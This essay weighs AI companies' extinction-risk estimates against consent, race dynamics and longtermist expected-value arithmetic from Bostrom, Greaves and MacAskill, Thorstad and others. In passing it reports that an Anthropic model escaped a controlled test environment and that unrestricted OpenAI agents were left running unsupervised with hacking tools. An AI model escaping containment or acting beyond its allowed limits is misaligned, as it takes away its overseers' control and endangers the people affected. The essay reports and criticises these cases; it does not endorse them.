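A closer precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, would have called off the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later denied that there had ever been any chance of this. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark nevertheless urged AI companies to follow Compton's example and calculate the odds of losing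 control of their systems, and a 10 percent chance would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

The comparison with aircraft is inexact, because engineers test aircraft parts until they know how often they fail, whereas Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. That difference doesn't help Anthropic much, because in aviation the builder has to show that the plane is safe. No regulator would certify a plane whose designers said that the risk felt like 10% and that they had no proper way to calculate it.

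In fairness, Hubinger's figure covers AI as a whole, and Anthropic is responsible only for the risk it adds. If closing Anthropic would cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%, the company would be imposing a risk of one in 1,000 on everybody. That is a hundredth of Hubinger's figure, but still more than 300 times what Compton would reportedly have accepted. The argument from consent therefore fails only if Anthropic adds practically no risk or makes the world safer.

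Altman has come closest to stating a threshold, though he gave no number. In October he told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that he meant hacks, scams and misuse, and that he ruled out accepting the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. Most people accept a similar trade for the benefits of cars.

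Any company that builds powerful AI takes some chance of losing control of it, so the question is how small that chance must be. Altman said in September that OpenAI shouldn't train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). In July he declined to put a number on AI wiping out humanity (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether his "no gamble" means one chance in a billion or one in fifty.

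### "It's happening anyway"

Amodei's main reason for building AI is that somebody else would if he didn't. He writes that if companies like his held back, they would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The Next Web rejected the charge of hypocrisy and described a trap in which everyone involved believes in the danger, but nobody thinks they can stop alone because the least worried developers would take the lead.

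In a hypothetical race among four companies, the risk of extinction is 10%. If one company dropped out, the risk would fall only to 9.9%, because the other three would carry on. If all four stopped, it would fall to 1%. Each company can truthfully say that leaving would make almost no difference, but together they add nine percentage points to the risk by racing.

This is a good reason not to expect much from one company's departure, but it is a weaker defense of taking part. A man who sells a gun to a customer he believes will shoot someone can't excuse himself by pointing out that there is another gun shop next door. The trap does give each company a strong reason to seek an agreement that binds all of them. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked for help with this in July, in an open letter urging the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI.

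After September 12 it was harder for the American companies to blame one another, because their leaders had all said in public that they wanted to go slower. They could still blame China. Coxon said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, but he took the problem of a global race seriously. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought preventing one might eventually require extraordinary measures, including a temporary ban on making models more capable. He left the details of these measures to others.

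### Does a careful company make things safer?

Amodei's stronger claim is that Anthropic reduces the total risk. He calls the process a "race to the top", in which a company shows it can be careful and still make money, and its competitors copy it. If he is right, the third premise of the argument from consent is false, and closing Anthropic would put everyone in more danger.

The claim depends on two opposing effects. Suppose Anthropic's safety research and example lower the risk by one percentage point, but its competition pushes everybody to move faster and raises the risk by two. The company is then doing harm, however sincere its researchers are, though it would be doing good if the figures were reversed. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to find out which effect is larger, and the people who know the evidence best work at the company.

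The race to the top has at least one example. In his essay, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access to Anthropic as its employees have. Within hours, his rival Altman called it a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces.

The promise may not be worth much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compares the plan to Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to act as an independent check. Banks tolerate on-site supervisors because the law requires them to. Evaluators whom AI companies admit voluntarily would probably earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn, which would give them a clear incentive to seek jobs at those companies, and Karpf predicts that many would. By December Amodei had published a second essay with principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026),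 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include mandatory access for evaluators and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Requiring access by law would answer part of Karpf's criticism.

The Next Web notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment that had not depended on what its competitors did, and that in April one of its models escaped from a controlled test environment. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman did put off OpenAI's share sale until 2027, calling it "ill-timed".

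A careful developer lowers the risk mainly by working out how to make superintelligence safe, but Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for this and isn't clearly on track to find one. Safety researchers like him may still be justified in staying, because less worried people would do their jobs if the most worried all resigned. That reason doesn't justify the company in making its models more capable.

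Hubinger's defenders can at least say that he was honest. The Next Web thought his number mattered because the person responsible for the work was willing to state it in his own name. Such honesty also let Sanders tell the public that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger. But being honest about a risk doesn't make it acceptable to run it. A driver who tells his passengers that he is drunk has behaved better than one who hides it, but they are no safer until someone stops him from driving.

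### The suspicion that it is marketing

Many critics don't believe the warnings. They say AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, raise their valuations and attract regulation that only large companies can afford to obey. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) also looks for a commercial explanation.

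Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) adds that he still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI in the same post. Hubinger presumably does gain if Anthropic prospers, but "we have no plan" is a strange way to promote a company. Axios' reporters had also talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Members of the forum where the term p(doom) first appeared were using it years before any company sold chatbots.

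The suspicion about regulation is harder to dismiss, because even a sincere person can favor rules that happen to suit his employer. Karpf takes this view of Amodei, saying that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. That is a reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

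This objection also conflicts with the argument from consent. If Hubinger doesn't believe his figure, he is lying about mass death, perhaps for money. That is a serious charge, but it means he isn't knowingly gambling with anyone's life. Critics who accuse the companies of both inventing the danger and knowingly exposing everyone to it are contradicting themselves.

### If the number is wrong

In his first essay, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that Anthropic's employees were claiming to build a weapon of mass destruction that they probably couldn't keep from going off by accident, and that they had no interest in stopping. But a few paragraphs later, he said he didn't believe that agents based on language models could become superintelligent by themselves or threaten humanity's existence. His follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says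 that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine.

This is consistent because Newport thinks the employees are sincere. He guesses that they and their leaders hold something like a religious belief that superintelligence will either heal or destroy the world. He allows that OpenAI may also have wanted impressive test results before selling shares, but thinks ideology explains more of the recklessness.

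If Newport is right about the technology, Anthropic isn't imposing a 10% risk of extinction on anyone, so the argument from consent no longer shows that people are in such danger. But the employees could still be at fault. Suppose a man points a revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing there is a one in ten chance that it is loaded. The revolver is empty, so the stranger was never in danger, but we would still blame the man for being willing to take the chance.

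We would also take away his other weapons, and Newport's case for intervention is similar. He thinks people who would "risk a digital holocaust" for a vision of the future can't be trusted with smaller dangers that do exist. His main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which he says OpenAI gave ordinary software agents hacking tools, removed their restrictions and left them running unsupervised because it badly wanted a good score on a hacking test. That charge of negligence doesn't depend on any probability of extinction. Newport believes giving up such experiments would barely affect the companies' expected revenue.

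The comparison with the gunman fits Hubinger poorly if he believes that Anthropic's presence reduces the danger. His job is to make AI safe, so he would be more like someone trying to unload the revolver while other people fight over it. He may be wrong about Anthropic's effect, but that is different from being willing to shoot. How much we should blame Anthropic's staff therefore depends partly on whether they honestly and reasonably believe in the race to the top, even if superintelligence is a fantasy.

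Newport is also more confident than the evidence allows. He says language models are more limited than OpenAI's press releases suggest. In the same week, Fortune reported that an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, sooner than Altman had expected. Such a system may still be unable to take over anything. But putting the chance of superintelligence near zero is also a forecast, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

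A reader objected that other people will build unsupervised agents whatever OpenAI does, so companies have to test what such agents can do. That is a fair defense of testing, but it doesn't explain why the test was so poorly contained.

### Warnings as evidence in court

Opponents of the AI companies could also use these warnings in court. For example, a group could ask a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, and cite statements by the companies' own leaders and staff that the technology could threaten humanity.

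The warnings would be awkward for the companies. If the companies stood by the warnings, they would help the group that was suing. If they argued that nobody can really know such odds, they would cast doubt on what their own people have told the public. But a warning is only evidence of what the speaker believed, so a court that wanted to know whether AI might kill everyone would need other evidence.

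A suit like this could also lead companies to keep quiet about the risk. Juries in mock trials seem to punish a company more when it has written down its analysis of a risk, so any competent lawyer would advise against writing one. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% exposes the company to less liability if he calls it "a serious concern". If Coxon is right, executives already speak more frankly in private. If they said even less in public, people would hear mostly from those who have resigned or who think the risk is small.

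So far, outsiders haven't seen this happen. Amodei published a warning of his own only four days after the angry reaction to Hubinger's post began. But anger harms a company much less than losing a lawsuit, so what happened in September is weak evidence about what lawyers will allow in future.

Whether a penalty encourages silence depends on what it punishes. A company that is liable because it stated a 10% chance of extinction can protect itself by saying nothing. Silence gains it little if it is instead liable for training a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, and a written record of its precautions might even help. Rules that require companies to report their risk assessments, or that let outside evaluators report incidents, also make silence harder. These are arguments for regulating the building of AI directly, whatever its developers say about the risk.

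Critics mostly blamed Herman Kahn, who described the danger of nuclear war, rather than the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose secret war plan was a large part of that danger.

The critics of 2026 have a stronger case, because Hubinger's employer, Anthropic, is also building the technology. His role is somewhere between Kahn's and that of the Joint Chiefs. He studies the danger for an organization that adds to it, much as Kahn did at RAND for the Air Force, but he doesn't decide how fast Anthropic proceeds. Amodei has far more say in that, so the argument from consent applies more strongly to him than to Hubinger, who supplied the number.

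## Longtermist arithmetic about billions of future lives

The argument from consent concerns people alive today, but longtermists also count those who will never be born if humanity dies out. Most later writers start from calculations by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first estimated how many possible lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars and that ten billion people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers can run conscious minds, the loss is far greater. Bostrom estimated that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷,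 which allows 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in total.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, even though his argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He wrote that for standard utilitarians, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

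### Bostrom's multiplication, step by step

Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a more modest sum that leaves out space travel and computer minds. He supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people. If each person lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶.

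He then claimed that reducing existential risk "by a mere one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. One percentage point is 0.01, and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 100 million. The expected gain is

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ = 100 million lives.

A hundred times a million is 100 million, so his result follows.

His second and more famous claim does not match its inputs. With computer minds, he put the possible future at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, and he supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct. He then considered a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain should be

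0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom wrote that the reduction in risk is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times more. An error that large would ruin most arguments, but it doesn't affect this one, because either total is vastly greater than the number of people alive.

Both sums depend on moral assumptions that Bostrom stated openly. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they exist yet. Anyone who thinks we have no duty to bring happy people into existence will reject the last assumption, which removes most of the 10¹⁶ lives from the sum.

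Bostrom quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and civilization might go on for a billion years.

### What $100 could buy

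In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use such totals to compare ways of spending $100. They start with anti-malarial bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then ask how many future lives $100 could add, on average, if spent on preventing catastrophes.

The answer depends on how many future people there could be. These are some of the possibilities they consider.

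| Where people live | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The Earth row assumes that humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. But the largest scenarios almost entirely determine the expected number of lives. Someone who gives a 0.01% chance to people filling the Milky Way has to add 10³² lives to that number, whatever they think about the Earth.

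Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. For readers who distrust such speculation, they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴.

| Use of the money | Lives per $100, if 10²⁴ are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
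| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

At an estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, work on AI is the only option in the table that still beats the nets, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. They admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for this. The 1% figure is the same kind of guess as Timothy Gowers's 0.1%, and the whole AI row depends on it.

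They also limit their claim to today's world, where hardly anyone spends money on these dangers. They say they aren't sure it would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best projects of this kind.

### "Mere ripples"

*Existential risks* (2002), the paper in which Bostrom introduced the term, describes disasters such as the world wars, AIDS and the Chernobyl accident as tragic for "the people immediately affected", but says that for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Bostrom's reason was that they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness or decided the long-term fate of the species.

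Bostrom was right about the fate of the species, but his claim about suffering is much less obvious. His 2013 paper includes a graph of world population on which the Holocaust and both world wars barely show. The graph can't support the claim about suffering because it shows only how many people were alive.

The philosopher Émile Torres, who once spent several months as a visiting scholar at a research center on existential risk, made this passage notorious. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres argues that longtermists "trivialize past atrocities" and give themselves a "moral excuse" to play down future ones. The argument has three steps:

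1. Longtermists judge actions by expected value and count a possible future life as much as an actual one.
2. Possible future lives are so numerous that a minute change in the risk of extinction outweighs any harm to people now alive.
3. So longtermists must treat an atrocity as minor unless it threatens humanity's survival, and must welcome one that makes survival slightly more likely.

Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other adds 10⁻⁸ to the probability that 10¹⁴ unborn people will come to exist. The expected gain from the second is also a million lives, so Torres says they would have to toss a coin to choose between them.

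Peter Singer made the same charge a few months later. He is a Princeton philosopher whose writing on poverty helped inspire effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) warned that looking at current problems through existential risk can "shrink those problems to almost nothing" while justifying almost anything that improves our odds of survival. In the full essay, republished by Common Dreams (2021), he pointed out that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He didn't suggest that any living longtermist would condone atrocities, but he noted that Marx hadn't imagined a regime terrorizing people in his name either.

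By Bostrom's Earth-only calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. A person who cared only about the total would be willing to kill 99 million people to achieve that reduction. None of these philosophers proposes this, but the multiplication doesn't rule it out, so the prohibition has to rest on something other than the arithmetic.

### The reverse of the complaint against Kahn

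Herman Kahn's critics accused him of making mass death look bearable, while Torres accuses longtermists of making it look minor by comparing it with an enormous number. The 160 million dead in the last row of Kahn's table amount to fewer than two for every 100 million of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation. By that calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by two in 100 million matters more than preventing that whole war, and the differences between the rows, which Kahn wanted his readers to notice, become negligible.

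Longtermists can answer, as Kahn did, that one disaster can be smaller than another and still be terrible. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the benefits available in the near future are small "in any absolute sense". Bostrom's defenders also accuse Torres of quoting selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom calling the collapse of civilization "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* adds Bostrom's next sentence, in which he suggests that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. This fairly corrects the picture of Bostrom's attitude, but it doesn't affect his priorities.

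The important difference is that Kahn used his numbers to argue for protecting the people he counted, whereas longtermists use theirs mostly to argue for spending money on something other than the people who are suffering now. Torres applies this point to climate change, which is likely to do great harm over the next few centuries but probably won't end humanity. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, had said that climate change was not an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. If extinction is all that matters, the flooding of the Maldives then becomes a much lower priority.

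### Limits on harming people

Greaves and MacAskill ask in a footnote whether the good long-term effects of the French Revolution would justify atrocities such as the guillotine. They say no for two reasons. First, some acts are so wrong that the rule against them is probably absolute or close to it. Second, there is nearly always another way to get a similar long-term benefit. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

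The second reason offers little protection in practice, because people who commit atrocities for a great cause usually believe there is no other way. The first is much stronger. It is a moral rule that longtermists can adopt in addition to the arithmetic, and many non-utilitarians already accept it. A strict utilitarian can't, because strict utilitarianism always favors the best total. Haydn Belfield, who defends longtermism, allows for such differences among longtermists. In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, he concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argues that newer versions of the view, such as Toby Ord's and Greaves and MacAskill's, avoid them.

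Bostrom also later took a less strict position. In 2013 he recommended maximizing the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but called this "at best" a rule of thumb and said there were clearly other moral ends.

A rule against harming people doesn't protect those who die because nobody helped them. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose one of the best options when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is modest and the act breaks no serious moral rule. Donations meet these conditions, so on their view a donor should generally fund work on AI with the $100 rather than malaria nets, even though a child may die for lack of a net. Bostrom warned more harshly against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

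Every choice between charities leaves somebody without help, and a donor who buys bed nets is not paying for cancer treatment. Torres therefore needs to show that longtermists give the wrong weight to future people. The most troubling example is from Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Most people who give to the global poor do so because they think lives in rich and poor countries are equally important, and Beckstead had said that they are by ordinary humanitarian standards.

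### Moral uncertainty

Perhaps nobody should be confident enough in any theory of value to accept such conclusions. Bostrom himself thinks our present understanding of value may well be confused, and he sees this as another reason to prevent extinction. If people survive and grow wiser, they can discover what matters and act on it, but extinction would leave them no options. This argument doesn't depend on the figure of 10¹⁶ lives. It also gives longtermists a reason to keep societies free and decent, because a tyranny that killed its critics would be bad at discovering its mistakes.

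Even someone who doubts that possible future lives count fully can conclude that those lives outweigh everyone alive today. Suppose they give only a 1% chance to the theory that such lives count fully. If they then average over moral theories, weighting each by its probability, the Earth-only future is still worth 10¹⁴ lives. Bostrom says it is an open question exactly how to act under moral uncertainty. To avoid this result, a person has to use a different method, such as giving each theory a limited share of their money and effort.

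### Counting only people now alive

The case for preventing extinction can be made without counting unborn people. In 2003 Bostrom considered a form of utilitarianism that cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. He placed this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

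Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI can be used in the same way. If $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% risk, the risk falls by one in 100,000, and the expected number of living people saved is

8.2 billion ÷ 100,000 = 82,000.

The cost is about $12,000 per life saved, three times as much as with malaria nets. If the people saved have 40 years left on average, that is around $300 per year of life, while many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars per year of life.

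The cost of saving a life depends heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 10%, as Evan Hubinger believes, and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, the money saves an expected 8.2 million lives, the same number as in Gowers's calculation, at about $120 each. That is more than 30 times as many lives per dollar as the nets save. Someone with a high p(doom) therefore doesn't need to count future lives in the Virgo Supercluster, and Torres's objection doesn't apply to their argument. But they still have to assume that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill guessed this when the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it, and further money presumably achieves less as more people do the work.

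Bostrom noted that if people alive today have even a 1% chance of living for billions of years with the help of future technology, the stakes for them are astronomical too. Someone who cares only about people alive today then has a reason to want the technology before those people die of old age, and has to weigh speed against safety.

Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future, such as reducing poverty and expanding education. He thought these were as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill doubt this kind of claim. Borrowing a phrase, they say it would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence" if the best way to help people today were also the best way to help people in a million years. Singer has continued to take the subject seriously. The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *New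 commentary by Peter Singer in Project Syndicate* (2024) announced an article he had based on the conclusions of a conference in Montenegro on existential risks.

### The risk in later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes their mathematics. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives depends on humanity surviving for a billion years once it has escaped today's dangers. But many people who worry about extinction put the risk at 15% to 20% in this century alone. If later centuries are equally dangerous, humanity will almost certainly not last nearly that long.

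Thorstad's simplest model, in *High risk, low reward*, gives every century the same risk *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of centuries that humanity will survive:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity survives an average of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more full centuries. The chance of surviving ten centuries is about 11%, and the chance of surviving a hundred is about one in five billion.

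Bostrom's example has a billion lives per century. Getting through the present century secures that century and, on average, four more, so it is worth five billion lives. A cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is then worth

10⁻⁸ × 5 billion = 50 lives,

compared with the 100 million that Bostrom calculated.

| Risk in every century | Expected centuries of survival | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
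|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 10 million |

In this model, the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less value they should place on making this century a little safer, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. The gain remains fairly small at high levels of risk even if each century is better than the last. For example, if the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, reducing this century's risk from 20% to 18% is still worth less than five centuries like the present one.

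Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, explains how Bostrom's calculation can be correct and still mislead. The calculation works if "risk" means the chance of extinction at any time in the next billion years. But then a cut of 10⁻⁸ is far from tiny. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would have to reduce the risk to roughly two in a million in each of the ten million centuries. People today may be able to make their own century safer, but they have little control over what happens a million years from now.

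Thorstad also reworked a 2017 study of biological threats, which Greaves and MacAskill had used for their pandemic estimate. In one of its models, spending $250 billion on protection would save years of life at a cost of $18 to $50 each. Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes, since people who escape a plague can still die in another catastrophe, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health programs cost about $100 per year of life.

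### Will the danger pass?

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought a civilization that invents dangerous technology might go through a "time of perils" and, if it survives, learn to control that technology. Thorstad agrees that the longtermists' conclusion would then hold, provided the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% from then on, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century.

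He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal to survive it. A person who faces those odds every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad examines several reasons to expect the danger to pass and finds them weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would make the risk thousands of times smaller. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that new technology causes most of the danger, and that safety research can add to it, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

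Thorstad leaves out the reason that probably matters most to people who fear AI. They think a superintelligence that did what people wanted could make "all the other risks", as Tallinn put it, much more manageable. He says in a footnote that the question is too difficult to address in a paper. That is understandable, but it leaves his argument incomplete against anyone who expects AI to end the time of perils in the next few decades, whether through catastrophe or lasting safety.

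A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog made a more general reply in December 2025. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that we should give at least some credence to the risk falling almost to zero, and that even a low credence leaves an enormous expected future. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it practically vanishes after this century. A cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is then worth about

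0.01 × 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 1 million lives.

If there is a 1% chance that the danger vanishes, Thorstad's correction reduces Bostrom's 100 million lives by a factor of only 100. This is a good reply to the constant-risk model, because nobody can be certain that the model is true. But the answer depends almost entirely on the 1%. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion gets a tenth of a life from the same formula, plus the 50 lives from the constant-risk case. No past experience shows which probability is right for the next ten million centuries.

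### Tiny chances of enormous futures

Nearly all of those million expected lives come from a single possibility with a one-in-ten-billion chance of occurring. Many people doubt that such a remote possibility should determine what anyone does.

Bostrom described the problem in a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that the expected value favors handing over the wallet.

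Philosophers call a rule *fanatical* if it tells people to give up any certain benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but anyone who takes it lets a thousand people die and will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument for longtermism could fail.

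Ignoring very small probabilities, the natural solution, has strange results of its own. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million would prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten people to a one-in-1,000,001 chance of saving everybody on Earth. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020 that the problem is general, using a chain of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each gamble offers a much greater benefit than the one before it at a slightly lower probability, so every swap looks sensible. Someone who accepts them all ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. To avoid this, they must either refuse some swap however much it offers, which Beckstead and Thomas call being timid, or have circular preferences.

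Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities aren't always so small. They estimate that spending $1 billion has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, while people wear cycle helmets to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of dying. By this reasoning, a government that spends the money is no more fanatical than a cyclist who wears a helmet. Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about individuals, since a $10,000 donation might have a one-in-ten-billion chance of changing the outcome.

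The comparison with the helmet leaves out the chance that a vast future follows survival. A cyclist who survives will probably have an ordinary human life, but preventing a catastrophe doesn't make it probable that people will fill the Milky Way. If the chance of that is 0.01%, the $1 billion has one chance in a billion of securing such a future, which accounts for nearly all the expected lives in the larger estimates. The comparison works much better if the argument counts only people alive now, or a future on Earth of fairly ordinary length.

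Greaves and Tarsney later distinguished two claims in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. The narrower claim is that a few neglected projects, such as preventing pandemics, are now extremely valuable for the far future. The broader claim is that effects on the far future should decide nearly every choice, and would still do so after the world had spent heavily on those projects. They think the usual arguments, even if they succeed, support only the narrower claim, and they reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. The narrower claim would redirect some research money and charitable donations. Torres's fears are mostly about the broader one, under which a government would judge a famine or a war mainly by its effect on the odds of a distant future.

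## Whether numbers make people take mass death seriously

People who publish a death toll or a probability of extinction usually want others to take the danger more seriously. Many psychologists doubt that a large number can have this effect. They use the term *psychic numbing* for the failure of feeling to grow in proportion to the number of victims. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had earlier used it for people at Hiroshima who stopped feeling anything so that they could keep going.

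Numbing can be mild or severe. In the mild form, each further death adds less feeling than the one before. If concern grew with the square root of the toll, a war with 40 million dead would disturb people only 1.4 times as much as a war with 20 million. In the severe form, concern falls as the toll rises, so a large number moves people less than a single victim does. Herman Kahn's table would still work on mildly numbed readers, who would find each row somewhat worse than the last, but it would backfire on severely numbed readers, who would care less as the tolls rose.

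### One hungry girl and three million children

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed each of them an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of one little girl. Others gave statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi, and the rest had both. Among the 159 participants, donations averaged $2.38 with the letter about the girl, $1.14 with the statistics and $1.43 with both.

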